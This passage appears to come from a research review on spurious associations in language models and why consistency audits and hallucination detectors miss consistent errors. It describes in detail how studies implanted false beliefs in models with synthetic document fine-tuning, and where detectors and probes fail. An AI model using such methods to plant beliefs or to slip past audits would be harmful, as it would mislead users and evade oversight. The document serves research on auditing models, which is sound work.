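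They used 24 false claims, ranging from plausible (the golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022) to absurd (gravity follows an inverse cube law). For each claim, they wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true and had a language model generate 40,000 documents consistent with that world. They then mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web documents and used LoRA to train Llama 3.3 70B on the mixture, usually with one model per claim, a method called synthetic document fine-tuning. For comparison, they tried stating the claim in a prompt and, separately, changing selected weights directly with an editing method called AlphaEdit.

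One of the claims was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To find out whether a model used the claim, the researchers gave it three kinds of indirect question:

- a practical task, such as writing code for a smart oven
- a question about a consequence, such as safety rules in a commercial bakery
- a rough estimate, such as a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens run

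The researchers tested whether the model would defend the claim. They told it that its training had included something false and asked it to answer from common sense. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that contained the claim, and had Claude argue against the claim over four turns.

Models trained on the documents or given the claim in their prompt generally used it in all three kinds of indirect question. Weight editing mostly failed to produce this effect. When challenged, the prompted models often gave up the claim, while the document-trained models kept it unless it was absurd. Qwen3-32B held the claims about as firmly after up to 1,200 tokens of extra reasoning, and it switched sides partway through in no more than about 10% of cases. Larger models held the implanted claims at least as firmly as smaller ones. The judge discarded ambiguous answers, so these results cover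 only the answers that took a side.

A model could also use a claim in one setting and reject it in another. The model trained on the inverse cube law applied it when solving physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text.

Slocum and colleagues also used probes to test whether the models represented the implanted claims as true. A probe trained on general knowledge usually classified the claims as true and the facts they had replaced as false. It did so for the prompted models too, although these models gave up the claims when challenged. In a stricter test, the researchers implanted both true and false claims in one model and trained probes to separate them. These probes identified most of the false claims, but not the most plausible ones about recent events.

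Training consistently implanted plausible false claims better than implausible ones. The probability that the original model gave to a false answer predicted how well the training worked, with an r² near 0.6 on most measures. The claim that a man called Petkov was born in Russia is very plausible, so a model might hold it as firmly as the best-implanted claims.

Varied documents worked about as well as paraphrases of a single text when the researchers asked about the claim directly, but much better when a question required reasoning from it. This is another reason to expect surname associations, which come from varied text, to affect answers to indirect questions. But Slocum and colleagues' documents stated each claim outright, whereas a model has to infer the surname link.

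### How often models use and defend a claim

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, adapted these tests to models playing historical figures. The claims they tested were false but matched the beliefs of the figures' time, such as the claim that light travels through a "luminiferous aether". They inserted a claim into the model's side of a conversation, challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and counted how often the model stood by it. They separately asked questions whose answers depended on the claim and counted how often the model reasoned from it.

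The table shows their results for Llama 3.3 70B. Open Character Training teaches the model to prefer replies in character, then trains it on self-descriptions written as the character. The last row shows a model that narrow fine-tuning had made broadly misaligned. The final column shows how far training moved false claims on a probe's scale, where 0 is the average false statement and 1 is the average true one.

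| Training | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim | Shift towards "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 14.2% | 34.5% | 0.05 |
| Open Character Training | 62.3% | 70.1% | 0.12 |
| Narrow fine-tuning that causes misalignment | 56% | 82% | 0.28 |

The last row isn't strictly comparable with the others because the researchers tested the misaligned model on different claims, many of them about atrocities or AI dominance. The 0.28 in that row covers only claims about historical atrocities.

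In every row, the model reasoned from a claim more often than it defended the claim. A spurious association could therefore affect an answer even if the model would withdraw the underlying claim when challenged. For example, if Petkov asks only about visas, nobody challenges the assumption that he is Russian.

In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) found a similar gap using a single model that could adopt many claims. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false claims, placing each claim in a marked section of the prompt before its documents. They then put new claims in that section and counted how often the model used them without mentioning the prompt. On simple questions, the rate rose from 9% in the original model to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000.

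When making estimates and answering questions about consequences, this model used most kinds of claim nearly as often as models trained on documents about just one claim. It gave up the claims more readily than those models did when the user repeatedly said it was wrong. Reinforcement learning that penalised any mention of the prompt improved some scores. Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge, however, that this could have taught the model to stop mentioning the prompt without changing how firmly it held the claims.

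### Claims labelled false

Ordinary text, such as a fact-check, often repeats a false claim to deny it. To test whether a denial prevents a model from learning the claim, Slocum and colleagues put a disclaimer at the top of every document, stating that the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also identified which parts were false.

Both disclaimers reduced the model's belief in the absurd claims but had little effect on its belief in the plausible ones. The model could interpret the disclaimers, and it easily identified the documents as false when the researchers asked directly whether they were trustworthy. It still absorbed the claims when trained on the documents.

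One possible explanation is the next-token loss. After the disclaimer, the document states that cakes bake at 450°F, and training raises the probability of those words whether or not the claim is true. The model could learn to expect the claim only after a disclaimer, but nothing in this training forces it to. Every document about cakes has the same disclaimer and claim, so a model that always expects 450°F predicts the documents just as well.

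Sutradhar and Roger's experiment shows that a model can learn to use false claims only when the prompt supplies them. Their model did this at a low learning rate, but at two higher rates it also began to assert the claims when the prompt did not supply them. The training documents covered many different claims, so the model had to use the prompt to predict which one would appear. They also trained it on ordinary questions with no claim in the prompt, which taught it to leave other answers unchanged.

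An instruction to pretend was much better than a disclaimer at keeping models from expressing false claims later. Slocum and colleagues trained models on conversations that began by listing false claims and telling the model to pretend they were true. When they removed this instruction for the test, the model no longer expressed the claims. Putting the same instruction in documents made the model express the claims less, but did not stop it completely. The researchers suggest that training on the conversations changed how the model plays a role, not its ordinary answers. The 14.2% defence rate after training on answers in character fits this explanation, though neither result proves it.

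Models also learned the claims equally well whether the documents attributed them to respected institutions, invented institutions or no source at all.

These findings suggest that adding a warning such as "a surname does not determine a birthplace" to biographies might do little to weaken the surname link. A counterexample, such as a biography of a Petkov from Plovdiv, would be more useful.

### Sentence structure as a cue

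A sentence's structure can also be the cue in a spurious association. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied whether models link a sentence's structure to its subject area and then answer from the structure instead of the meaning. They defined structure as the sequence of parts of speech, such as an adverb followed by a verb and a noun.

They fine-tuned OLMo-2 models of three sizes on about 21,600 statements about places, people, organisations and creative works. Each kind of fact had its own sentence structure. For example, statements about which country a place is in took the form "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France". They kept the wording vague so that it would not reveal the kind of fact.

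They then tested whether the models could complete the statements with the right name. In each cell below, the first figure is accuracy with the structure the model had seen for that kind of fact, and the second is accuracy with a structure borrowed from another kind. Paraphrasing changes the structure, so for paraphrases the two figures are accuracy on paraphrases of those two forms.

| Wording | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion |
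|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 93% / 42% | 92% / 51% | 94% / 40% |
| Synonyms | 91% / 40% | 91% / 43% | 93% / 42% |
| Antonyms | 90% / 41% | 90% / 49% | 93% / 56% |
| Random words with the same parts of speech | 24% / 25% | 22% / 27% | 13% / 24% |
| Paraphrases | 53% / 44% | 75% / 63% | 84% / 50% |

These figures are for instruction-tuned models, but the base models gave similar results. With the original wording, borrowing a structure from another subject area cut accuracy by 41 to 54 percentage points, and larger models were no less affected. The models had clearly learned to connect structure with subject area.

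The experiment is weaker evidence that models put structure above meaning. Because the wording was vague, the structure was often the only sign of which fact the researchers wanted. In one test, the expected completion for the United Kingdom was "London", but the sentence had the form used for countries and the model answered "England". That answer is reasonable, since the wording called only for something associated with the United Kingdom.

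The antonyms are also less informative than they seem. One altered sentence described a place as "perceived to lack a superficial detachment" from its country. Lacking a detachment is much the same as having an association, so the original answer still makes sense. When the researchers used random words, accuracy fell below 30%, so structure alone was rarely enough to produce the right answer.

Shaib and colleagues also tested models on existing instruction data. They used synonyms to reword questions from a task that asks whether a short message is positive or negative. OLMo-2-7B was 85% accurate on questions they classed as familiar and 48% accurate on those they classed as unfamiliar. For GPT-4o, the figures were 69% and 36%, although nobody outside OpenAI could confirm that it had trained on this dataset. They also reported that changing a prompt's sentence structure can affect whether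 a model refuses a harmful request.

The way they sorted the questions could by itself produce much of this gap. They classed a question form as familiar if the model had answered correctly with the original wording, and unfamiliar otherwise. A model that fails on one wording will often fail on a close synonym, whatever the reason for the first failure. Sorting the question forms by how often they appeared with each task in the training data, which OLMo-2's developers have published, would avoid this problem.

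## How audits for contradictions work and what they cannot see

An auditor examining a released model, unlike researchers who plant an association, usually doesn't know what to look for, and may not have a list of right answers either. Contradiction audits work without this information because they only compare a model's answers with each other. If two answers can't both be true, at least one is wrong. Some of these audits ask one question many times, and others ask several questions whose answers must be consistent.

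### Sampling one question many times

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, had GPT-3 write 238 passages in the style of Wikipedia articles. For each passage, they generated 20 more samples at a temperature of 1, which means drawing each token according to the model's own probabilities. In one version of the method, a language model judges whether each sample supports a given sentence of the main passage. The sentence's suspicion score is the fraction of samples judged not to support it. If 18 of the 20 samples support "Petkov was born in Russia", the score is only 0.1. A sample that never mentions his birthplace also counts as not supporting the sentence, so omissions can raise the score even if no sample contradicts it.

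The method assumes that repeated answers to the same prompt will agree if the model has learned the fact and vary if it is making the answer up. Manakul and colleagues contrast the prompt "Lionel Messi is a", where "footballer" is by far the most likely continuation, with "John Smith is a", where many professions are plausible. "Ivan Petkov was born in" doesn't fit this contrast because the surname makes one answer much more likely than the others, even though the model may have learned no more about Petkov than about John Smith.

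Two samples can also differ in wording and agree in meaning. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, dealt with this by sampling several answers, grouping those that mean the same thing and measuring how spread out the groups are. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other, given the question. If p(c) is the total probability of group c, the semantic entropy is

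SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

Suppose a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 if these count as three different answers. It falls to 0.33 if the first two are grouped together, which better reflects how little doubt there is.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, added a version for models whose probabilities aren't available. It sets p(c) to the share of samples in group c. The table applies it to ten invented answers.

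| Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| Ten different birthdays | 2.30 |
| "Russia" six times, "Bulgaria" four times | 0.67 |
| "Russia" nine times, "Bulgaria" once | 0.33 |
| "Russia" ten times | 0 |
| "Bulgaria" ten times | 0 |

The last two rows get the same score, though only "Bulgaria" is right, because the formula uses the sizes of the groups and not which group is correct. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for "confabulations", which are wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They exclude systematic failures of reasoning or generalisation, which include the surname error.

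The score also depends on how detailed the answers are. In one of their examples, a model said that the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service in "1998" in some samples and on "1 October 1998" in others. The method put these in separate groups and wrongly reported a confabulation. An auditor could use this sensitivity by asking for the city as well as the country. A model may be able to infer only the country from a surname, so one that always answers "Russia" might name Moscow, Kazan and Omsk when asked for Petkov's city of birth. Those differing answers would suggest that the model has no record of Petkov's birth. They wouldn't show that the country is wrong, since a model could have learned someone's country without learning their city.

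### How strong an association has to be to escape

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that the model repeats, in equivalent words, in each of 15 further samples. If the model gives its most common wrong answer with probability q and the samples are independent, all k samples match that answer with probability q^k.

| Probability of the favoured wrong answer (q) | Chance that all 15 samples match it |
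|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.86 |
| 0.95 | 0.46 |
| 0.90 | 0.21 |
| 0.80 | 0.04 |
| 0.60 | 0.0005 |

The chance of complete agreement falls steeply, so it is likely only for strong associations. In the invented corpus from the first section, 90% of people with "-kov" surnames were born in Russia. A model that reproduced this share exactly would show at least one disagreement in about four out of five sets of 15 samples.

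Temperature can greatly change the chance that all 15 samples match. Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. Tan and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5. If the choice is between two single-token answers with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.5 increases the first probability to 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01), or about 0.988. The chance that all 15 samples match then rises from 0.21 to 0.83, even though the model is the same.

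More samples are of limited help. If a model gives the same wrong answer with probability q = 0.99, an auditor would need about 300 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one different answer. A model that gives the right answer with probability 0.99 would produce different answers just as rarely, so seeing one would not show that the usual answer is wrong.

There is some evidence that associations raise q in real models. Wang and colleagues asked several large models, including GPT-5, factual questions ten times each and recorded how often the most common answer appeared. Agreement was higher when the things named in the question and the answer often occurred in the same Wikipedia articles. Co-occurrence is a rough proxy for spurious association, because true facts also make names occur together. Newer detectors still have difficulty with consistently confident errors. *From Tokens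 to Semantics* (2026) combines semantic entropy with token probabilities from all the samples, but still lists these errors as hard to identify.

### Asking questions that have to fit together

Asking a model different but related questions can uncover contradictions that repeating the same question misses. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) describes such a check as a rule that if the questions are related in a certain way, the true answers must be related in a matching way. For example, a team can't win the World Cup without surviving the group stage, so a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If the model breaks this rule, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, but the check can't show which.

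When GPT-4 answered forecasting questions, the sum of its probabilities for an event and its opposite differed from 1 by more than 0.2 in 10.9% of pairs. Its violations of Bayes' rule exceeded the same threshold in 58.8% of cases, though they were measured on a different scale.

*BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea to plain facts about animals and plants. The researchers put yes-or-no questions to a model called Macaw and checked its answers against rules they had written, such as "if X is a dog, then X has a tail". They measured inconsistency as the share of rules that the answers broke, counting only rules whose "if" part the model accepted. A solver then changed answers to reduce the violations, with a penalty for each change that depended on the model's confidence. Consistency rose from about 73% to 96%, and accuracy (F1, a score that balances missed facts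 against false ones) from 69 to 86.

Two of their examples show why the gain in accuracy isn't guaranteed. Macaw classified a pine as both a plant and a vertebrate. The solver rejected "vertebrate", because rejecting "plant" would have clashed with other answers, such as that a pine is a tree. But it also changed a correct answer, classifying a rat as a cat on the grounds that rats have tails and catch mice. The solver keeps whichever answers have more support from the others. Suppose a model answers that Petkov has a Russian passport, had a Russian childhood and speaks Russian as his first language, each with a confidence of 0.8. It also answers, correctly and with a confidence of 0.9, that he was born and raised in Plovdiv. If the rules treat the three wrong answers as incompatible with the correct one, dropping the three carries a total penalty of 2.4 and dropping the correct one carries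 a penalty of 0.9, so the solver would drop the correct one.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, put ten probability rules on a common scale. They treat a model's probabilities as prices and compute the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against them, whatever happens. If the model gives an event probability a and its opposite probability b, the guaranteed profit is

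V = −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

If a model gives a statement probability a = 0.5 and its negation b = 0.6, V is about 0.01, the threshold for failing a check. If it gives "born in Russia" 0.99 and "not born in Russia" 0.01, V is exactly 0. Among the forecasters tested, those with fewer violations tended to be more accurate. But adjusting a forecaster's probabilities to remove violations did not improve its accuracy.

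Recent models do well on some demanding versions of these checks. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested the law of total probability, which says that the probability of an event X is the average of its probabilities under each possible state z, weighted by how likely each state is:

P(X) = Σ P(z) P(X | z)

He asked seven models for each of these quantities in separate conversations. The models had to infer z, such as whether a news source was careful, from records. The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the values implied by their other answers by less than two percentage points on average.

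Even when the two values nearly matched, the models' average error against the truth was between 0.21 and 0.41 in log-odds, or roughly five to ten percentage points for probabilities near 50%. Some of that error came from questions that used words such as "usually" instead of numbers. The gap between the two values gives only a minimum for the sum of their errors, and that minimum is zero when both are wrong by the same amount in the same direction.

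### The argument from coherent wrong answers

A possible world is a complete account of how things might be that contains no contradictions. If an audit flags only sets of answers that can't all be true, its rules must hold in every possible world. In one such world, Ivan Petkov was born in Moscow, holds a Russian passport, grew up speaking Russian and later moved to Plovdiv to work as a dentist. A model that answers every question as though this world were real breaks none of the rules, so the audit never flags it, however many questions the auditor adds.

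Paleka and colleagues define a check as a condition that every feasible combination of outcomes must satisfy. Violating a check therefore proves that there is an error, but errors that are consistent with one another can pass. Fluri and colleagues likewise chose rules that avoid false alarms over rules that catch more errors, and they warn that a model that passes simple checks may still be wrong.

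The argument also applies to uncertain answers. Any probabilities that come from a single distribution over possible worlds will pass the audit, even if that distribution puts nearly all its weight on the wrong worlds. The invented answers below are about the real Petkov, who was born in Bulgaria and grew up speaking Bulgarian. A stands for "born in Russia" and B for "first language is Russian".

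| Check | The model's answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) = 0.99, P(not A) = 0.01 | Sum is 1 |
| Entailment | P(born in Moscow) = 0.60, P(A) = 0.99 | Moscow is no likelier than Russia |
| Total probability | P(B given A) = 0.98, P(B given not A) = 0.10, P(B) = 0.971 | 0.99 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.971 |
| Bayes' rule | P(A given B) = 0.999 | 0.999 × 0.971 = 0.98 × 0.99 |

A surname association is likely to produce wrong answers that are consistent with each other, because the model soundly infers the birthplace, the passport and the first language from the same wrong guess. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) scores a model as coherent if it accepts a statement, accepts that this implies a second statement, and accepts the second one. These answers would get full marks on that test. The paper reports accuracy separately because coherent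 answers can be wrong.

Real models only approximate such a single distribution. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' probabilities were rarely exactly coherent, but that modest adjustments were generally enough to make them so. Coherence seems to grow with capability. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable pretrained models updated their probabilities more closely in line with the theorem. A model that reasons better will more reliably infer what follows from a wrong birthplace, so an auditor will have fewer contradictions to find.

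Simple rules can also produce consistent mistakes. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to make bail decisions for 1,560 suspects, then made each suspect's criminal record better or worse without changing the demographic details. The model refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one for only 78 suspects (5%). The researchers suggest that the model was applying simple rules, which need not be legally correct, to a handful of facts. A spurious association is a simple rule of this sort, and a model that based its decisions on a demographic cue would pass this check every time, because the cue never changes.

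An audit can catch a false answer about pines because the model has learned so many other facts about them that the answer must eventually contradict one. The model may have learned nothing else about Petkov, and most of what it might have learned, such as that he works in Plovdiv, would make a Russian birthplace less likely without ruling it out. An auditor could add looser rules, for instance that dentists in Plovdiv were usually born in Bulgaria. These would catch the false answer about Petkov, but they would also flag every true answer about a dentist who had moved there from Russia. Such rules are themselves associations, much like the ones that turned the rat into a cat.

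### When contradictions do expose an association

An audit for contradictions is blind to a spurious association only when the model's answers agree with each other. Contradictions can reveal the association if the model has also learned the correct fact, if another cue points to a different answer, or if the association is weak enough that other answers appear in the samples.

Potash found two clear examples of a model's correct answers contradicting its spurious one. The question concerned 300 batteries from two production lines. Of the 196 that technicians had charged slowly, 132 (67.35%) kept most of their capacity. But the technicians had used slow charging mainly on batteries from the older line, which lasted longer under slow charging than those from the newer line. Charging all 300 slowly would have given a rate of 60.5%. When asked for that rate, DeepSeek V4-Pro gave the misleading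 0.6735. In separate conversations it correctly gave each line's share of the batteries and each line's rate, which together imply 0.605. GLM 5.3 made the same mistake about fast charging. Each mistake was a single answer, and the prompt contained every number needed to correct it. With a half-remembered biography, the auditor would instead have to find a question that brings out the correct fact.

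Weak associations show up as disagreement between samples, as the figures for q = 0.6 suggest. Disagreement between answers to related questions can also reveal them. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text, by asking whether a label applied and, separately, whether it did not. The sum of the two probabilities differed from 1 by 0.064 on average, and the differences were concentrated where Jev was uncertain. If spurious associations follow the same pattern, a strong one would produce few contradictions.

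Comparing a model's answers about individuals with its estimate for the whole group can reveal overconfidence even when its answers about each person are consistent. Suppose a model is given only the surnames of 1,000 people, all ending in "-kov". If it gives each person a 99% chance of having been born in Russia, the expected number of Russian births is 990, so an estimate of about 900 for the group would contradict its individual answers. But a model would pass this check if it used 90% for both the individuals and the group, even for patients at a clinic in Sofia, where 90% is far too high.

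Contradictions can also have causes unrelated to any association. Qwen3.8-27B, which Li and his co-authors compared with Jev, rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs when they read its answer from the probabilities of its first token. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) reports that models changed their answer to a negated question only 28.9% to 62.6% of the time, and less often when they had been confident in the original answer. Such a model might reply "Russia" both when asked where Petkov was born and when asked to name a country where he wasn't. A model that confidently gave the right birthplace could make the same mistake, so the contradiction is weak evidence of an association with the surname. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) warns that negated questions can also make a model more likely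 to agree with the questioner, and suggests neutral openings such as "Is it true that" and "Is it false that".

### Setting two cues against each other

An auditor can try to get a model to contradict itself by writing questions that stress different cues about the same person. Suppose a record says that Ivan Petkov started primary school in Plovdiv and is now a dentist in Varna, but doesn't give his birthplace. The auditor supplies this record in two separate conversations. In the first, the auditor asks, "Is it true that Mr Petkov was born in Russia?" In the second, the auditor asks, "Is it true that the man who started school in Plovdiv was born in Bulgaria?" If the surname decides the first answer and the school decides the second, the model answers yes to both, though he can't have been born in both countries.

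Both conversations have to include the same record. If one gave only the name and the other only the school, two different answers could both be reasonable guesses from the evidence given. Even with the full record, a contradiction shows that the wording changed which cue the model relied on, but not which cue was misleading. A model might also weigh the cues together and give the same answer both times, either "Russia" or "Bulgaria". If it answered "Russia" both times, the audit would again miss it.

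To write this pair, the auditor has to suspect that surnames affect the model's answers about birthplaces, think of another cue that points to a different birthplace, and expect the model to respond to that cue. Without such suspicions, an auditor with 200 candidate cues has 19,900 pairs to try for each outcome, before any variation in wording.

Automated search can help find contradictions. Fluri and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to look for chess positions that a strong engine judged inconsistently, and it found up to nine times as many severe failures as random sampling did. But they had already supplied the rule that rotating or mirroring certain boards shouldn't change the evaluation. For Petkov, the equivalent rule is that changing the surname shouldn't change a birthplace that the record already establishes. An auditor who knows this rule can test it directly with matched pairs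 that differ only in the surname.

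## Tests of consistency checks on consistent errors

A check that looks for disagreement among a model's answers should miss a wrong answer that the model gives every time. Two groups measured how badly such checks do on these errors. Tan and colleagues collected errors that existing models repeated, whatever the cause. Wang and colleagues planted a link between surnames and personal details in small models and varied its strength to see how this affected detection.

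### Sorting errors by whether they repeat

Tan and colleagues used two question sets with known answers, SciQ (science) and TriviaQA (trivia). They recorded the answer a model gives when it always picks the most probable next token, then used 15 further samples to sort the wrong answers into self-consistent and inconsistent errors.

Inconsistent errors fell steeply with model size across nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, which ranged from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common, so they make up a larger share of the mistakes in larger models.

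Faulty answer keys may explain part of this. If the listed answer to a question is wrong or out of date, a model that repeatedly gives the right one will count as consistently wrong, and a larger model will do no better. Tan and colleagues checked 300 of the automatic grades by hand and disagreed with one, but accurate grading against the key doesn't prove that the key is right.

To compare detectors, they built two test sets for each model and each set of questions. The errors were all self-consistent in one test set and all inconsistent in the other. Each test set had equal numbers of errors and correct answers. The table gives AUROC. The middle columns are for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, and the last column gives the range over four models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, and Mistral 12B) and both sets of questions.

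| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Consistent errors | Consistent errors, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.54 |
| Average log-probability of the answer's tokens | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.46 to 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.53 to 0.75 |
| Probe trained on the other set of questions | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.69 to 0.79 |
| Probe trained on the same set of questions | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.75 to 0.86 |
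| Same-set probe combined with a probe on a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.81 to 0.93 |

The collapse of semantic entropy, which measures how much the sampled answers differ in meaning, was close to inevitable, because the researchers had selected these errors for their agreement. Suppose every consistent error has an entropy of exactly zero. It then ties with any correct answer whose samples all agree, and gets a lower suspicion score than any correct answer whose samples vary. If v is the share of correct answers that vary,

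AUROC = (1 − v) / 2

A score of 0.46 therefore needs only 8% of the correct answers to vary. Two of the eight scores were slightly above 0.5, so the entropies can't all have been zero. The formula still explains why most scores fell below chance, since a few correct answers varied and hardly any errors did.

The probes are more informative, since nobody selected the errors by looking at the model's activations. Probes trained and tested on the same questions still lost between 6 and 14 points on consistent errors. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) argues that the information needed to tell right answers from wrong ones is often missing even from a model's internal states. Scores of 0.75 to 0.86 suggest that these models' internal states held some of that information, though the signal was weaker than for other errors and harder to use on a new subject.

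Tan and colleagues did not establish what caused the errors, but they mention misconceptions in the training data and biases from supervised training as possibilities. Some of the errors may be falsehoods copied from the training data, and others may come from spurious associations. Their results show how detectors perform on consistent errors, but not how often spurious associations make errors consistent.

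### A surname link of adjustable strength

Wang and colleagues studied that step directly. They generated profiles of 20,000 invented people, each with a date of birth, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and employer's city. They tied surnames to particular values of these attributes. With probability ρ, a person received the value tied to their surname, and otherwise the program picked a value at random. At ρ = 0 surnames are unrelated to the attributes, and at ρ = 0.9 a surname nearly always predicts them correctly.

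They pretrained small GPT-2-type models on 10,000 of these people, describing each one in 50 different wordings. They then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about 5,000 of the same people. To test detectors, they took 2,000 people from the pretraining data and made a fictitious double of each by changing the middle name. Each double kept the original surname, so any association the model had learned with that surname still applied. They asked the model for the birthplaces of both groups, and the detector had to distinguish answers about the original people from answers about their doubles.

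The detectors included perplexity (how improbable the model finds its own answer), two measures of entropy over possible next tokens, a score based on attention patterns, and a linear probe. Some worked well at ρ = 0, but AUROC fell sharply as ρ rose, and at ρ = 0.9 most could no longer reliably separate made-up answers from genuine ones. Accuracy also fell, as did the share of made-up answers that a detector caught while wrongly flagging at most 5% of genuine ones.

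A small calculation shows why perplexity stops working. Suppose there are 200 possible cities, each with a one-token name, and the model has learned exactly how reliably surnames predict birthplaces. It gives 99% probability to the birthplace of anyone it has memorised. For anyone else, its best guess is the city tied to the surname, with probability ρ + (1 − ρ)/200.

| ρ | Probability of the best guess for a stranger | Perplexity for a stranger | Perplexity for a memorised person |
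|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 200 | 1.01 |
| 0.5 | 50.25% | 1.99 | 1.01 |
| 0.9 | 90.05% | 1.11 | 1.01 |

At ρ = 0.9 a gap remains between 1.11 and 1.01, but a real model's recall is better for some people than for others, and that variation can easily hide so small a gap. The experiment's results are consistent with this explanation, since the models named the city tied to a stranger's surname more often as ρ increased.

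The researchers repeated the test with SmolLM2-1.7B, an existing open model. They rewrote the profiles in more natural prose, mixed them with ordinary web text, continued pretraining the model on the mixture and then fine-tuned it. The detectors weakened in the same way. The repeat is useful because SmolLM2 had already learned ordinary language from a large corpus, but an association added so late may be stronger than one learned from the start of pretraining.

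Wang and colleagues also tried a cue unrelated to names. During fine-tuning, they paired questions about one attribute, such as a person's profession, with fixed wording. Without this pairing, perplexity separated genuine from made-up answers almost perfectly (an AUROC of about 1.0), but it failed badly as the pairing became more regular.

These tests measure whether a detector can distinguish recalled answers from guesses, not whether it can distinguish true answers from false ones. The doubles don't exist, so they have no true birthplace. If they did exist and came from the same population, a guess based on the surname would be correct about nine times in ten at ρ = 0.9. A detector that lets these guesses through would pass many correct answers along with the wrong ones. It still lets through the wrong guess for Ivan Petkov of Plovdiv, who is one of the exceptions.

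### Training a model to say "I don't know"

One remedy for guessing is refusal fine-tuning, in which developers train the model on questions it can't answer, with "I don't know" as the correct response. Wang and colleagues added such questions about people who were missing from the pretraining data. They tested the models on 5,000 known people and 5,000 unknown ones whose names followed the same distribution, so the models couldn't use the names to decide when to refuse.

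Stronger surname links made the models refuse fewer of the questions about strangers and correctly answer fewer of the questions about known people. Models with 100 million parameters and models with 1 billion showed the same decline.

A closer analysis of one mid-sized model found that it hardly ever gave a wrong answer about a known person. Almost all of the lost accuracy came from the model replying "I don't know" about people whose details it had seen in training. This is probably because refusal training has to rely on some internal difference between familiar and unfamiliar people, which is harder to find if the surname produces a confident answer for both. The model would then treat some familiar people as unfamiliar.

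The refusal examples contained the surnames, so the association was active during fine-tuning. But "I don't know" is not a counterexample to the link between a surname and a city, as a person with a "-kov" surname born in Plovdiv would be. It teaches the model a different response to some of the same questions, which can leave the link in place.

Training a model to refuse questions about some attributes also did little to make it refuse questions about others. A model that learned to refuse questions about strangers' birthplaces would probably still name their employers. In these follow-up tests, refusals always made up 12% of the fine-tuning data, so covering more attributes left fewer examples for each. Commercial assistants are far larger and train on much more varied refusals, so they may generalise better. The flat trend between 100 million and 1 billion parameters is weak evidence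 about them.

### Co-occurrence as a stand-in

Nobody can set ρ in a finished commercial model, so Wang and colleagues estimated the strength of associations from Wikipedia. They asked GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B short factual questions from the SimpleQA test. A language model then picked out the people, organisations and other entities in each question and in the most common of ten answers.

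The researchers measured association by Jaccard similarity, the number of articles that mention both entities divided by the number that mention at least one. If 100 articles mention the first, 50 mention the second and 30 mention both, the similarity is 30/120, or 0.25. The researchers sorted the answers into five groups by this measure.

In the groups with more co-occurrence, the models gave more consistent answers and also rated their confidence higher. On the two smaller open models, Wang and colleagues could run the same detectors as in the surname experiment. All the detectors got worse as co-occurrence rose, and most were barely better than chance in the top group.

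One question was which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. The correct answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, but a model answered with the Association for Computing Machinery. The phrase "computer scientist" had a similarity of 0.0785 with the Association and 0.0099 with the Academy, while Adve's name had almost no similarity with either (0.0006 and 0.0002). The model seems to have based its answer on her profession, much as a model might answer "Russia" because a surname ends in "-kov".

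True facts also raise co-occurrence, so the rise in agreement proves little by itself. A model that knows a subject well should be both confident and consistent about it. The detectors' failure is harder to explain this way, because they had to separate right from wrong answers within each group. But the groups may differ in other ways. For example, errors in the top group may be near misses, such as naming a closely related organisation, which could be hard to detect for reasons unrelated to co-occurrence. The researchers did not alter any association in these four models, so the test can't establish that co-occurrence caused the errors.

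### Why confidence fails in the theorem

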